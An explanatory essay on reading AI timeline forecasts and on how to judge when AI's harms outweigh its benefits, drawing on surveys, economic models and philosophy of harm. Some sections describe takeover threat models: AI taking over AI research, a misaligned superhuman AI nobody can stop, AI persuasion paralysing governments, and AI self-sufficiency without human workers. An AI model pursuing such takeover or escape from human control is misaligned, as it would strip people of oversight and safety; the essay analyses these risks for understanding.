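# When AI might do more harm than good, and why researchers give such different dates for general intelligence

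## How to read a forecast about AI

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is usually an estimate of when machines will reach a stated level of ability. Many readers also want to know in what year AI will turn from helpful to harmful. That depends both on what machines can do and on how their use affects people, which varies with who uses them, for what, and under which rules. Most published dates are only for a level of ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Provisionally, AGI can mean AI able to do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though exact definitions differ.

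The people who run the large surveys ask separately when general intelligence will arrive and whether AI's effects will be good or bad. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave a year for AGI and separately judged whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) told AI researchers to assume that machines better than humans at every task would exist at some point, then asked how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. The answers to that question are not tied to a date. Neither team asked for a year in which harm would overtake benefit, so neither survey provides one.

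### A timeline is a spread of years

In forecasting, a timeline is an estimate of when a milestone will arrive. It is properly a probability distribution, though people tend to quote it as a single year. Each year gets some share of the probability, and the rest goes to "much later" or "never". Adding up the shares through a given year gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the year in which this total reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive before it as after. The quartiles are the years in which the total reaches 25% and 75%. The median and quartiles are both examples of quantiles. The mode is the single most probable year, the peak of the distribution, and unlike a quantile it has no fixed share of the probability on either side.

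For AI milestones, the mode usually comes before the median. A future milestone can't arrive in the past but could be decades away, so the probability curve climbs steeply and falls slowly, with a long right tail. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the curve that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI early, held at the start of 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. The median was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, leaving a 20% chance that the date falls outside that range. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood all this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. He thinks this is a better summary than "four years", which most people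 would take to mean "between three and five".

Kokotajlo's best-known work shows how much trouble the difference can cause. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, changing it would have been annoying. Lifland later told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that basically everyone on the team had seen 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

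In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, had pushed back its date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group objected that the press had compared an old mode with a newer figure of another kind. Some articles had also attributed to Kokotajlo a model output that was based on Lifland's settings. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035.

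A reader of Ord's essay thought it a bit disingenuous to name a scenario after its mode, the single most likely year, and said 2029 or 2030 would have been fairer. Lifland answered that using the mode is acceptable if it is not too far out on the curve and the authors are open about it. Another reader compared the problem to planning a project. Someone who lists the steps may arrive at four months but still expect the project to take six, because something unforeseen will go wrong. In the same way, a scenario told step by step leaves out most of the delays that a median forecast has to include.

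### Forecasts with a condition attached

Many AI forecasts are conditional. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they urge the industry to pause. If companies paused, 2027 could end without such an AI, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its condition had not been met.

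To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, the reader has to supply the probability of the condition. Write C for "nobody deliberately slows down" and t for a date. Then

P(by t) = P(C) × P(by t, given C) + P(not C) × P(by t, given not C).

Suppose someone gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if there is no slowdown, and no chance of arriving by then if there is one. If they think there is a 75% chance of no slowdown, the overall chance is 45%. Allowing for a slowdown has moved their median date past 2027, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

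Some forecasts depend on stronger assumptions than others. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stated its forecasts on the condition that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible, which is a much stronger assumption than that nobody deliberately slows it down. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to assume only that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption".

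The Forecasting Research Institute put a condition of another kind into its AGI question. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050 with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%, and three quarters of 80% is 60%, so the year in which these experts would think AGI as likely as not lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

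### Doubt within one forecaster and disagreement among many

Answers to a survey can be widely spread because each expert is unsure, or because each is fairly sure of a different answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, distinguished these cases by asking every expert for a median and the lower and upper quartiles.

Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert answered 18%. Experts disagreed, with a quarter giving a median of 9% or less and a quarter giving 30% or more. The typical expert's own uncertainty was about as large, with quartiles of 9% and 28%. Murphy and colleagues then combined the experts' probability curves into one and split its variance, a standard measure of spread, into the average of the individual variances, which reflects each expert's uncertainty,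 and the variance of the individual means, which reflects disagreement. Uncertainty accounted for 53% of the total and disagreement for 47%. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement for 51%.

About half of the spread in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, so even the right expert would leave a reader with a wide range of dates. If nearly all of the spread came from disagreement, most of the experts would have to be badly wrong, and finding the few good ones would settle the matter. Ord makes a similar point about three forecasters who in 2023 gave very different medians for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, but whose distributions overlapped a good deal. He concludes that everyone should hold a broad distribution, since informed people disagree and any of them may be seeing more clearly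 than oneself. One reader replied that deferring to other experts barely changed their own estimate, and that most people should plan for early dates anyway, because their work has more effect if AI arrives early. One can accept that advice about planning and still hold a broad distribution.

A shaded band around a survey's average curve may show how precisely the average is known, rather than respondents' doubt or disagreement. In Grace and colleagues' results, the band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 only because more people took part, and respondents' views were no closer together.

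### Three sources and their leanings

The work-hours figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run about once a month since June 2025. Its first three rounds included answers from 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, LEAP is the best of the three for seeing whether they change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that repeated questioning may help distinguish real changes of view from noise. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, though these can provide little incentive on a question about 2050.

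The panel differs from the group invited to join it in two known ways. According to Murphy and colleagues, 28% of respondents had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement strongly interested in risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences left the main results unchanged, but reweighting can only correct for recorded traits. The background figures shown to panelists may also have caused errors. For the work-hours question, panelists saw a current level of 2%, but a later version of the underlying paper put it at about 4%. If they anchored on the 2% figure, as people often do, their forecasts may be too low.

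The wording of LEAP's questions also matters. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic commenting under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" description in 2030, rather than a probability, and the institute changed its text. The AGI question also depends on the panel's judgment, since AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

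The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is broader and less frequent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, by its lead author, lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences; 738 answered in 2022 (17% of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). The survey is useful for showing what the research field at large believes, beyond the few who write about timelines. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so the survey evidently did not attract mainly enthusiasts and alarmists, but the forecasts may be less accurate as a result. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

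The form of the question made a large difference to ESPAI respondents' forecasts. Half were given probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given years and asked for probabilities. The first method put a 50% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published curve combines the two. Each person gives only three points, so the analysts fit a smooth curve through them and then average everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps require judgement. A median year from ESPAI therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices, and a difference of a few years between two such figures may mean little.

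The AI Futures Project, the small team around Kokotajlo and Lifland, publishes a quantitative model of AI progress and revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Unlike a survey, the model lets outsiders see which assumptions produce which date, and change them. Outsiders can also see how much the dates depend on the assumptions. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved the median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years.

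The team's forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo says that moving from 2027 to 2028 was mainly due to an argument Lifland was developing with a colleague. The team's members also hold firm views on policy and have called for a pause. These are reasons not to count agreement among them as several pieces of evidence, though neither makes their dates wrong. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland made a similar correction for other people's views until about 2021, leaning towards later dates partly because people who go into AI and AI safety are selected for expecting early ones.

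## What it means for AI to do more harm than good

AI does net harm when its harms exceed its benefits, and the year someone gives for that depends on how they count both. They can judge each year separately or keep a running total, and include only the harms that have happened or also those that might. They also have to decide what the world would be like without AI, whose gains and losses matter, and whether to measure them in money, lives, freedom or something else. Two people who agree on everything AI has done so far can still give dates ten years apart because they made these choices differently.

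Harms that might happen count as expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of losing 500 counts as a loss of 5 every year, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### An invented ledger

Suppose AI brings benefits worth 100 this year and harms worth 20, and that benefits grow by 20% a year and harms by 40%. All of these numbers are invented. After t years the benefits are 100 × 1.2^t and the harms are 20 × 1.4^t, so the two are equal when

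(1.4 / 1.2)^t = 5, which gives t ≈ 10.4.

If this year is year 0, AI's yearly good minus its harm falls from 41 in year 10 to −67 in year 11. By then AI has built up a surplus of about 1,240 from the good years, so the running total doesn't turn negative until year 14.

Neither date is much use to someone deciding what to do now, because they can't change the past and want to know about the years ahead. Adding up this year and the next 20 gives a loss of about 36,000, because the figures for the late years are much larger than those for the early ones. By that count, AI already does more harm than good. But neither growth rate is likely to hold for 20 years, so this long sum is also the least reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for a forward-looking judgement of this kind, about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years.

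The example can also include a catastrophe that would do 100,000 units of harm and has the same small chance of happening every year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is 10 a year, and the yearly balance turns negative about five weeks sooner than before. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 100 a year, which is more than this year's surplus of 80, so the expected balance is negative today. By year 2 the benefits have grown enough to make the balance positive, and it stays positive until year 10, when growth in the ordinary harms makes it negative again. "The year AI becomes harmful" could therefore mean either of two years. If the yearly chance is above about 1 in 675, no year has a positive expected balance.

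| What goes into the count | When AI does net harm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harms, each year separately | From year 11 |
| Ordinary harms, running total | From year 14 |
| Ordinary harms, this year and the next 20 together | Already, judged from today |
| Each year separately, with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe | From year 11 |
| Each year separately, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe | Years 0 and 1, then from year 10 |

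Someone who counted only harms that had already happened would probably never notice the difference between the last two rows. Even at a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, there is a 99% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen in the first ten years, so ten years without it would be little evidence of which row they were in.

### Compared with which world?

The benefits of a technology are whatever people would have lacked without it, and that is hard to establish even long afterwards. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to calculate what railroads had added to the American economy by 1890, by comparing the real America with one that moved its freight by river and canal. He put their contribution at 5% of output at most, according to the Minneapolis Fed, whereas earlier historians had often presumed that the country could not have done without them. Newer research, which looked county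 by county at what access to railroads did for factories, found that output in 1890 would have been 24.8% lower without railroads, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank.

These researchers studied a past century with good records, and their estimates still differed by a factor of five. For AI, nobody knows what ordinary software and other inventions would have achieved in its place. Suppose half of AI's benefits in the invented ledger would have come without it. AI then gets credit for 50 this year instead of 100, and the yearly balance turns negative in year 6 rather than year 11.

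When people use a technology partly because others do, whether it counts as a benefit or a harm can depend on the comparison. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* describes experiments in which college students put a price on TikTok and Instagram. As Brookings (2026) reports, the students valued four weeks of TikTok at $55 on average. The same users were willing to pay an average of $24 to have it switched off for their whole campus, themselves included. Including the minority of students who didn't use TikTok raised that figure to $43. TikTok therefore leaves the average user better off than being the only one without it, but worse off than if nobody on campus had it.

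AI tools could work the same way if students or employees use them mainly to keep up with one another. High spending on AI would then be poor evidence that its users are better off than if nobody had it.

Most philosophical accounts of what it is to harm someone rest on a comparison of this kind. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) sets out the standard account, on which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if they would have been better off in the closest possible world where it didn't happen. The "closest" such world is, roughly, the one most like the real world.

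The standard account of harm has a well-known difficulty with harms that prevent worse ones. Suppose a violent man chokes someone, but would have torn his victim apart if he had not been practising anger management. The victim is better off than he would have been, so on the standard account the choking did him no overall harm, which most people find absurd. Something similar could happen in a race between AI companies. A company might release a dangerous system and say that a less careful rival was about to release a worse one. If that is true, the release may have left people better off than they would otherwise have been. The rival may be able to make the same excuse about a third company, and so on, until no single release counts as harmful although people are plainly worse off than if none had happened. A date for net harm therefore has to compare the actual world with one in which none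 of the companies built such systems. That world differs from ours much more than one in which a single company held back, and it is harder to describe.

Adam Wingårdh of LSE (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. If that holds for a single injury, it surely holds for several decades of world history without AI. One can still list the ways such a world might have gone, give each a probability and take an average, but the result depends on what someone chose to list.

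A "historical" comparison, which measures people's lives against how they were before AI instead of against an imagined world without it, gives AI the credit or blame for everything else that changes in the meantime. A rise in wages or the outbreak of a war would affect the verdict on AI even if AI had nothing to do with it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects both comparisons and holds that some conditions, such as pain or injury, are harms in themselves. Her view works well for identifying victims, but weighing harm against benefit also requires a baseline for measuring the benefits.

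### Adding up unlike things

The ledger also depended on the assumption that one unit can measure everything AI does. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two problems that people often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit, such as dollars, can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better than the other, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation of that sort holds between them. Incommensurable things may still be comparable. For example, there may be no common unit for the value of a new car and a donation to Oxfam, but the donation can still be morally better.

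Cost-benefit analysis works by adding and subtracting, so the lack of a common unit is a serious problem for it. Chang concludes that such methods are at best crude heuristics where values are incommensurable. She also argues that nothing is simply better than anything else, only better in some respect. The claim that AI does more harm than good is likewise incomplete until we specify the respect. AI could make a country richer and less free in the same year, and whether that was a good year depends on whether we are asking about prosperity, freedom or a wider idea of a good society that includes both.

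Even after we settle the respect in which we're judging AI, there may be no exact year in which its harm begins to outweigh its good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains why with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the two weren't equal. Similarly, if neither the benefit of cheaper medicine nor the harm of more surveillance outweighs the other, and making the medicine slightly cheaper still doesn't settle it, the benefit and the harm were never exactly equal.

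Philosophers disagree about why some options are hard to compare, and each explanation has a different consequence for the date when AI starts to do more harm than good. Some think every pair of options has a true ranking, even if we don't know it. On this view, there is an exact year in which AI becomes harmful, though perhaps nobody could find out which. Others think the comparison is vague. A man losing his hair becomes bald without any particular hair making the difference, and AI might become harmful in the same gradual way. Chang thinks some things are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal, as with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If AI's benefits and harms can be on a par, they might stay so for years.

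Chang points out that an outstanding example of one value can usually be compared with a feeble example of another, even if the values themselves are not comparable. People don't need a common unit to see that slightly cheaper groceries don't justify a police state. Less one-sided cases are the hardest to judge, so people may agree that AI is doing more good than harm in one year and more harm than good in another, yet have no way to date the change.

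The choice of unit also matters less than it might seem if one group gets most of the benefits and another bears most of the harms. In the invented ledger, a group that gets a fifth of the benefits and all of the harms breaks even this year and loses every year after, while everyone else only gains. Adding the groups together gives year 11 as the date when AI does more harm than good, which is wrong for both groups.

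### Harm without a catastrophe

AI could do more harm than good without causing a disaster, although much of the public argument is about disasters. In *Harms of AI* (2021), the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that AI could damage competition, privacy, work and democracy even while functioning as its makers intend, if companies keep developing it along its current path and governments leave it unregulated.

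Several of these harms arise because the person who makes a decision doesn't bear all of its consequences. When people share their data, they also reveal something about others who resemble them. Companies can then learn about those others without asking them, which makes everybody's data cheap and leads people to share too much of it. Companies that know more about their customers' weaknesses than the customers do can steer them towards purchases they will regret.

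Automation can go wrong in a similar way. For example, a worker might earn $25 an hour but produce only $15 an hour in the next best job. If a machine can do the same work for $20 an hour, the employer saves $5 an hour by buying it. But society spends $20 on the machine to free up labour worth $15, and is $5 worse off. Acemoglu thinks companies will automate too much for this reason among others, pushing down wages without making workers much more productive. He also worries in the essay that AI weakens democratic debate and strengthens governments and corporations against citizens and workers.

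Acemoglu wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that these costs were imminent or substantial. He also wrote that they were not inherent in the technology, since companies and governments could develop it differently. He wanted people to understand the harms early because they might become hard or impossible to reverse before they were obvious.

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) argues that some of the new work AI creates may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. If he is right, output and profits are poor measures of whether AI is doing good, because the salaries and revenue from such work would count as benefits.

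### Jones's model of the gamble

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked on the opposite case, in which AI could make everyone much richer but could also kill them. He told SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, that AI could be more important than electricity or the internet but potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he tries to work out how much of that danger would be worth accepting for the growth.

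In Jones's first model, society runs advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, and each year there is a chance δ that everyone dies. At the end,

consumption is c = c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT).

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that any survivors then consume c each year forever. A living person gets wellbeing u(c) each year, and being dead counts as zero.

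Whether to run AI for another year depends on two quantities. The cost is a chance δ of losing u(c). The gain is extra consumption of g × c, which has to be multiplied by u′(c), the wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future multiply both sides equally, so they cancel. Society should carry on until cost and gain are equal, which happens when

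v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 2% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. If the risk is 1% instead, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v(c) to have risen to 10.

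How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and v(c) rises much faster. Society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

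In this model, AI is equally dangerous every year. Society stops using it because people have become richer and have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. AI could therefore start to do more harm than good without any change in the technology. That would mean the expected harm from another year of AI exceeded the benefit, although using AI up to then would still have been worth the risk overall.

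By the same reasoning, richer people should accept less risk than poorer people. With γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the AI would be worth running for the poorer person but not for the richer one.

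Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts AI, and faces a one-time chance δ that everyone dies immediately, or carries on with growth of 2% a year and a death rate of 1%. If U stands for the total wellbeing of everyone over time, adopting AI is worthwhile as long as δ is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

| Curvature γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
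|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The entries are the largest risks of extinction worth taking. With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because wellbeing has a ceiling and people are already fairly close to it. Longer lives justify far more risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and in Jones's words lives saved are "in the same units" as lives lost, so they don't lose their value as people get richer.

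If AI brings only wealth, caring about future generations favours caution. As the weight on future people approaches the weight on people today, the acceptable risk falls to zero. But if AI also lengthens lives, future people would enjoy the longer lives too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This result assumes that having twice as many people alive at any time is twice as good, which many philosophers would dispute.

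Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and the model is more useful for seeing what the answer depends on than for finding the answer. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting until research has made AI safer, which might be better than either adopting it now or giving it up. The model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and they would accept less risk. To get a date from the model, we would also have to know how the risk changes from year to year.

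### When tiny probabilities decide everything

In the invented ledger, the answer for today depended on whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which figure is right. A critic of expected values can make the problem worse by imagining a bigger disaster. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 100 million adds as much to the expected harm as the 1 in 1,000 catastrophe did. If this is the right way to count, whoever can imagine the worst outcome wins the argument. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems worth the money.

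Extravagant hopes for AI raise the same problem as extravagant fears. In Jones's model with γ at 1 or below, an AI that brought infinite consumption would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers higher values of γ, which cap how much anyone can gain.

One reply is that the probabilities people argue about are not tiny. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts, Jones adds, think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases Jones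 considers, spending at least 1% of output every year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

This shows that the case for taking catastrophe seriously doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or vast numbers of unborn people. It does assume that the experts are roughly right about the risk, and it supports spending on safety rather than the conclusion that AI does net harm. Someone who put the risk at one in a billion would find, by the same calculation, that removing it was worth one cent per person. As long as the stakes are finite and of a familiar size, a tiny probability gets a tiny weight. The objection succeeds against calculations with unlimited stakes, such as those that give all future people full weight forever. In those, any risk to humanity, however small, can outweigh every benefit to people alive now.

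We can also work backwards from this year's surplus of 80 in the ledger, which disappears if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 1,250. People who put that chance at 1 in 100 can conclude that AI does more harm than good this year, and people who put it at one in a million can conclude the opposite, without either group needing a precise measurement. Someone whose estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 can't draw either conclusion yet, because the range includes the threshold, and more careful arithmetic won't change that. Leaving the catastrophe out of the sum wouldn't help either, because that assumes its probability is zero, which no one has measured.

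## Why a date for general intelligence is not a date for net harm

After Kokotajlo moved one forecast later, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had rolled back his "timeline for AI doom". The forecast was about when AI would be able to write software by itself and so speed up its own development. To get from there to a year in which AI does more harm than good, a reader needs an argument roughly like this one:

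1. AGI will arrive at some date.
2. The harm AI does depends mainly on how capable it is.
3. Once AI reaches the level of AGI, its harms exceed its benefits.
4. Therefore AI starts to do net harm when AGI arrives.

The argument also holds only if AI does more good than harm at every lower level of ability. Otherwise, net harm could start sooner. Nobody knows that AGI will arrive at all, and the median expert on the LEAP panel left a 20% chance that it won't come this century. Even if everyone knew the date, they couldn't infer from it when net harm begins.

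### Capability and harm can come apart

An AI system could do great damage without general intelligence, because breaking into computers takes only some of the abilities that make it up. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. How much harm Astra actually does also depends on who uses it and how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

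Harm can also come later than the capability. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares AI with electricity, which changed the economy only after people had turned the scientific principles into products and reorganised their work around them. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself, and says this possibility deserves to be taken seriously.

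Ord thinks there could be a long delay even after such a break. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) might be like an exceptionally bright graduate when it leaves the data centre. Any company would give it an entry-level job, but it would know little about the culture of Apple or how a newspaper handles a story that makes enemies. Ord guesses it could take six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

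Slow adoption delays both benefits and harms, but it may delay benefits more. A criminal with a copy of a model can attack a hospital's computers this week, while the hospital may need years to test the same model and change how its staff work. If so, a sudden jump in capability could worsen the balance of benefit and harm at first, even if the technology eventually did people a lot of good.

The balance of benefit and harm could also improve as AI becomes more capable, if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases, reverse ageing, help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. If earlier AI had been doing net harm for some years, such a system could end that period.

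*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rejects a stronger version of this hope, that people should work only on alignment now and leave every other problem to the aligned superintelligence. Waiting would make sense for some problems, such as drug discovery, where an AI may soon swamp years of human work. But the paper argues that other preparations can't wait. For example, a small group could seize power using an AI that does exactly what they want, and it would then be too late for the AI to help protect everyone else.

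### Six dates that people run together

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events people may mean when they talk about how long we have. The right-hand column below shows what each would mean for a count of harms and benefits.

| Event | What it would mean for the count |
|---|---|
| Some AI has a stated set of abilities | Nothing yet, until it acts or someone uses it |
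| AI changes the physical world | More benefit, more harm or both |
| AI takes over AI research, and people are out of the loop | People may find it harder to check what is being built, but there may be no damage |
| Human decisions can no longer change how things turn out | A bad outcome may be certain but still years away |
| AI is visibly in charge | Very bad on most ways of counting, though it depends on how AI treats people |
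| Everyone is dead | The harm is total |

None of these is the date when harm overtakes benefit. AI could do net harm for decades without taking over anything, or take over AI research while leaving nearly everyone better off. The events needn't happen in this order, and some may have no exact date. Mowshowitz doesn't expect AI's self-improvement to begin at a precise moment, but still finds it useful to talk about the point when it has clearly begun.

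The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has proposed a further milestone, self-sufficiency, which Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses. An AI population is self-sufficient if it has the mines, factories, robots and power plants to maintain itself and grow without human labour. An AI might outthink every scientist long before then, but until AI is self-sufficient, an AI that got rid of people would lose the workers who keep it running.

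### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people trying to reduce the risk of an AI takeover should plan around the date when they lose the ability to do much about it. That may come years before AI is firmly in control, which is when most people would date the takeover. Someone who starts a ten-year research project because they expect a takeover in 15 years could finish on time and still be too late, if the outcome was settled in year eight.

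Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI under control but doesn't know how to align it. Other developers are about to build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can stop them. In the second, many weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are making so much money that nobody can win a political fight to slow AI down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but its persuasion has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take a warning about AI seriously.

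Only the first of these requires anything like AGI. If Kokotajlo is right about the other two, the point of no return could come before both general intelligence and any visible disaster. Acemoglu had a similar worry about harms to work and democracy. Ord has compared the problem with climate change, whose effects come long after the actions that cause them.

These are examples of what could happen, and Kokotajlo offers no evidence that any of them is happening. There is also no instrument that would show when the point had passed. The timing also depends on what a person or institution can do, since a researcher who can only publish papers may run out of options years before a government that can shut down data centres. Kokotajlo accepts that people might lose control gradually, and that they might already have begun to.

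Still, the argument is a good reason not to wait until AI does more harm than good before acting. In the year when the outcome is settled, AI could be curing diseases and raising incomes, and its effects that year would look excellent. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely, but realistically possible, that the point of no return will come in 2027.

### Multiplying the chances

A forecast of AGI can still be part of a forecast of net harm. For any year t,

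P(net harm by t) = P(AGI by t) × P(net harm by t, given AGI by t) + P(no AGI by t) × P(net harm by t, given no AGI by t).

Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, while Clara thinks there is a 20% chance. Anna gives a 5% chance that AGI would lead to net harm, and Ben and Clara both give 50%. The table shows each person's overall estimate of the chance of net harm by 2040, first ignoring the possibility of net harm without AGI, then assuming a 20% chance of net harm if AGI doesn't arrive. All the numbers are invented.

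| | AGI by 2040 | Net harm, given AGI | Chance of net harm through AGI | Total, if net harm has a 20% chance without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 5% | 3% | 11% |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| Clara | 20% | 50% | 10% | 26% |

Ben and Clara disagree only about the timeline, and their estimates of the chance of net harm through AGI differ threefold. Anna and Ben have the same timeline and would be on the same side in a debate about when AGI will arrive, but their estimates differ tenfold because they disagree about the consequences.

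The last column includes the chance that AI does net harm without AGI. Clara's estimate rises the most, because she thinks AGI is least likely, and it is now about two thirds of Ben's instead of one third. The date of AGI should therefore matter less to someone who thinks ordinary AI could well do more harm than good.

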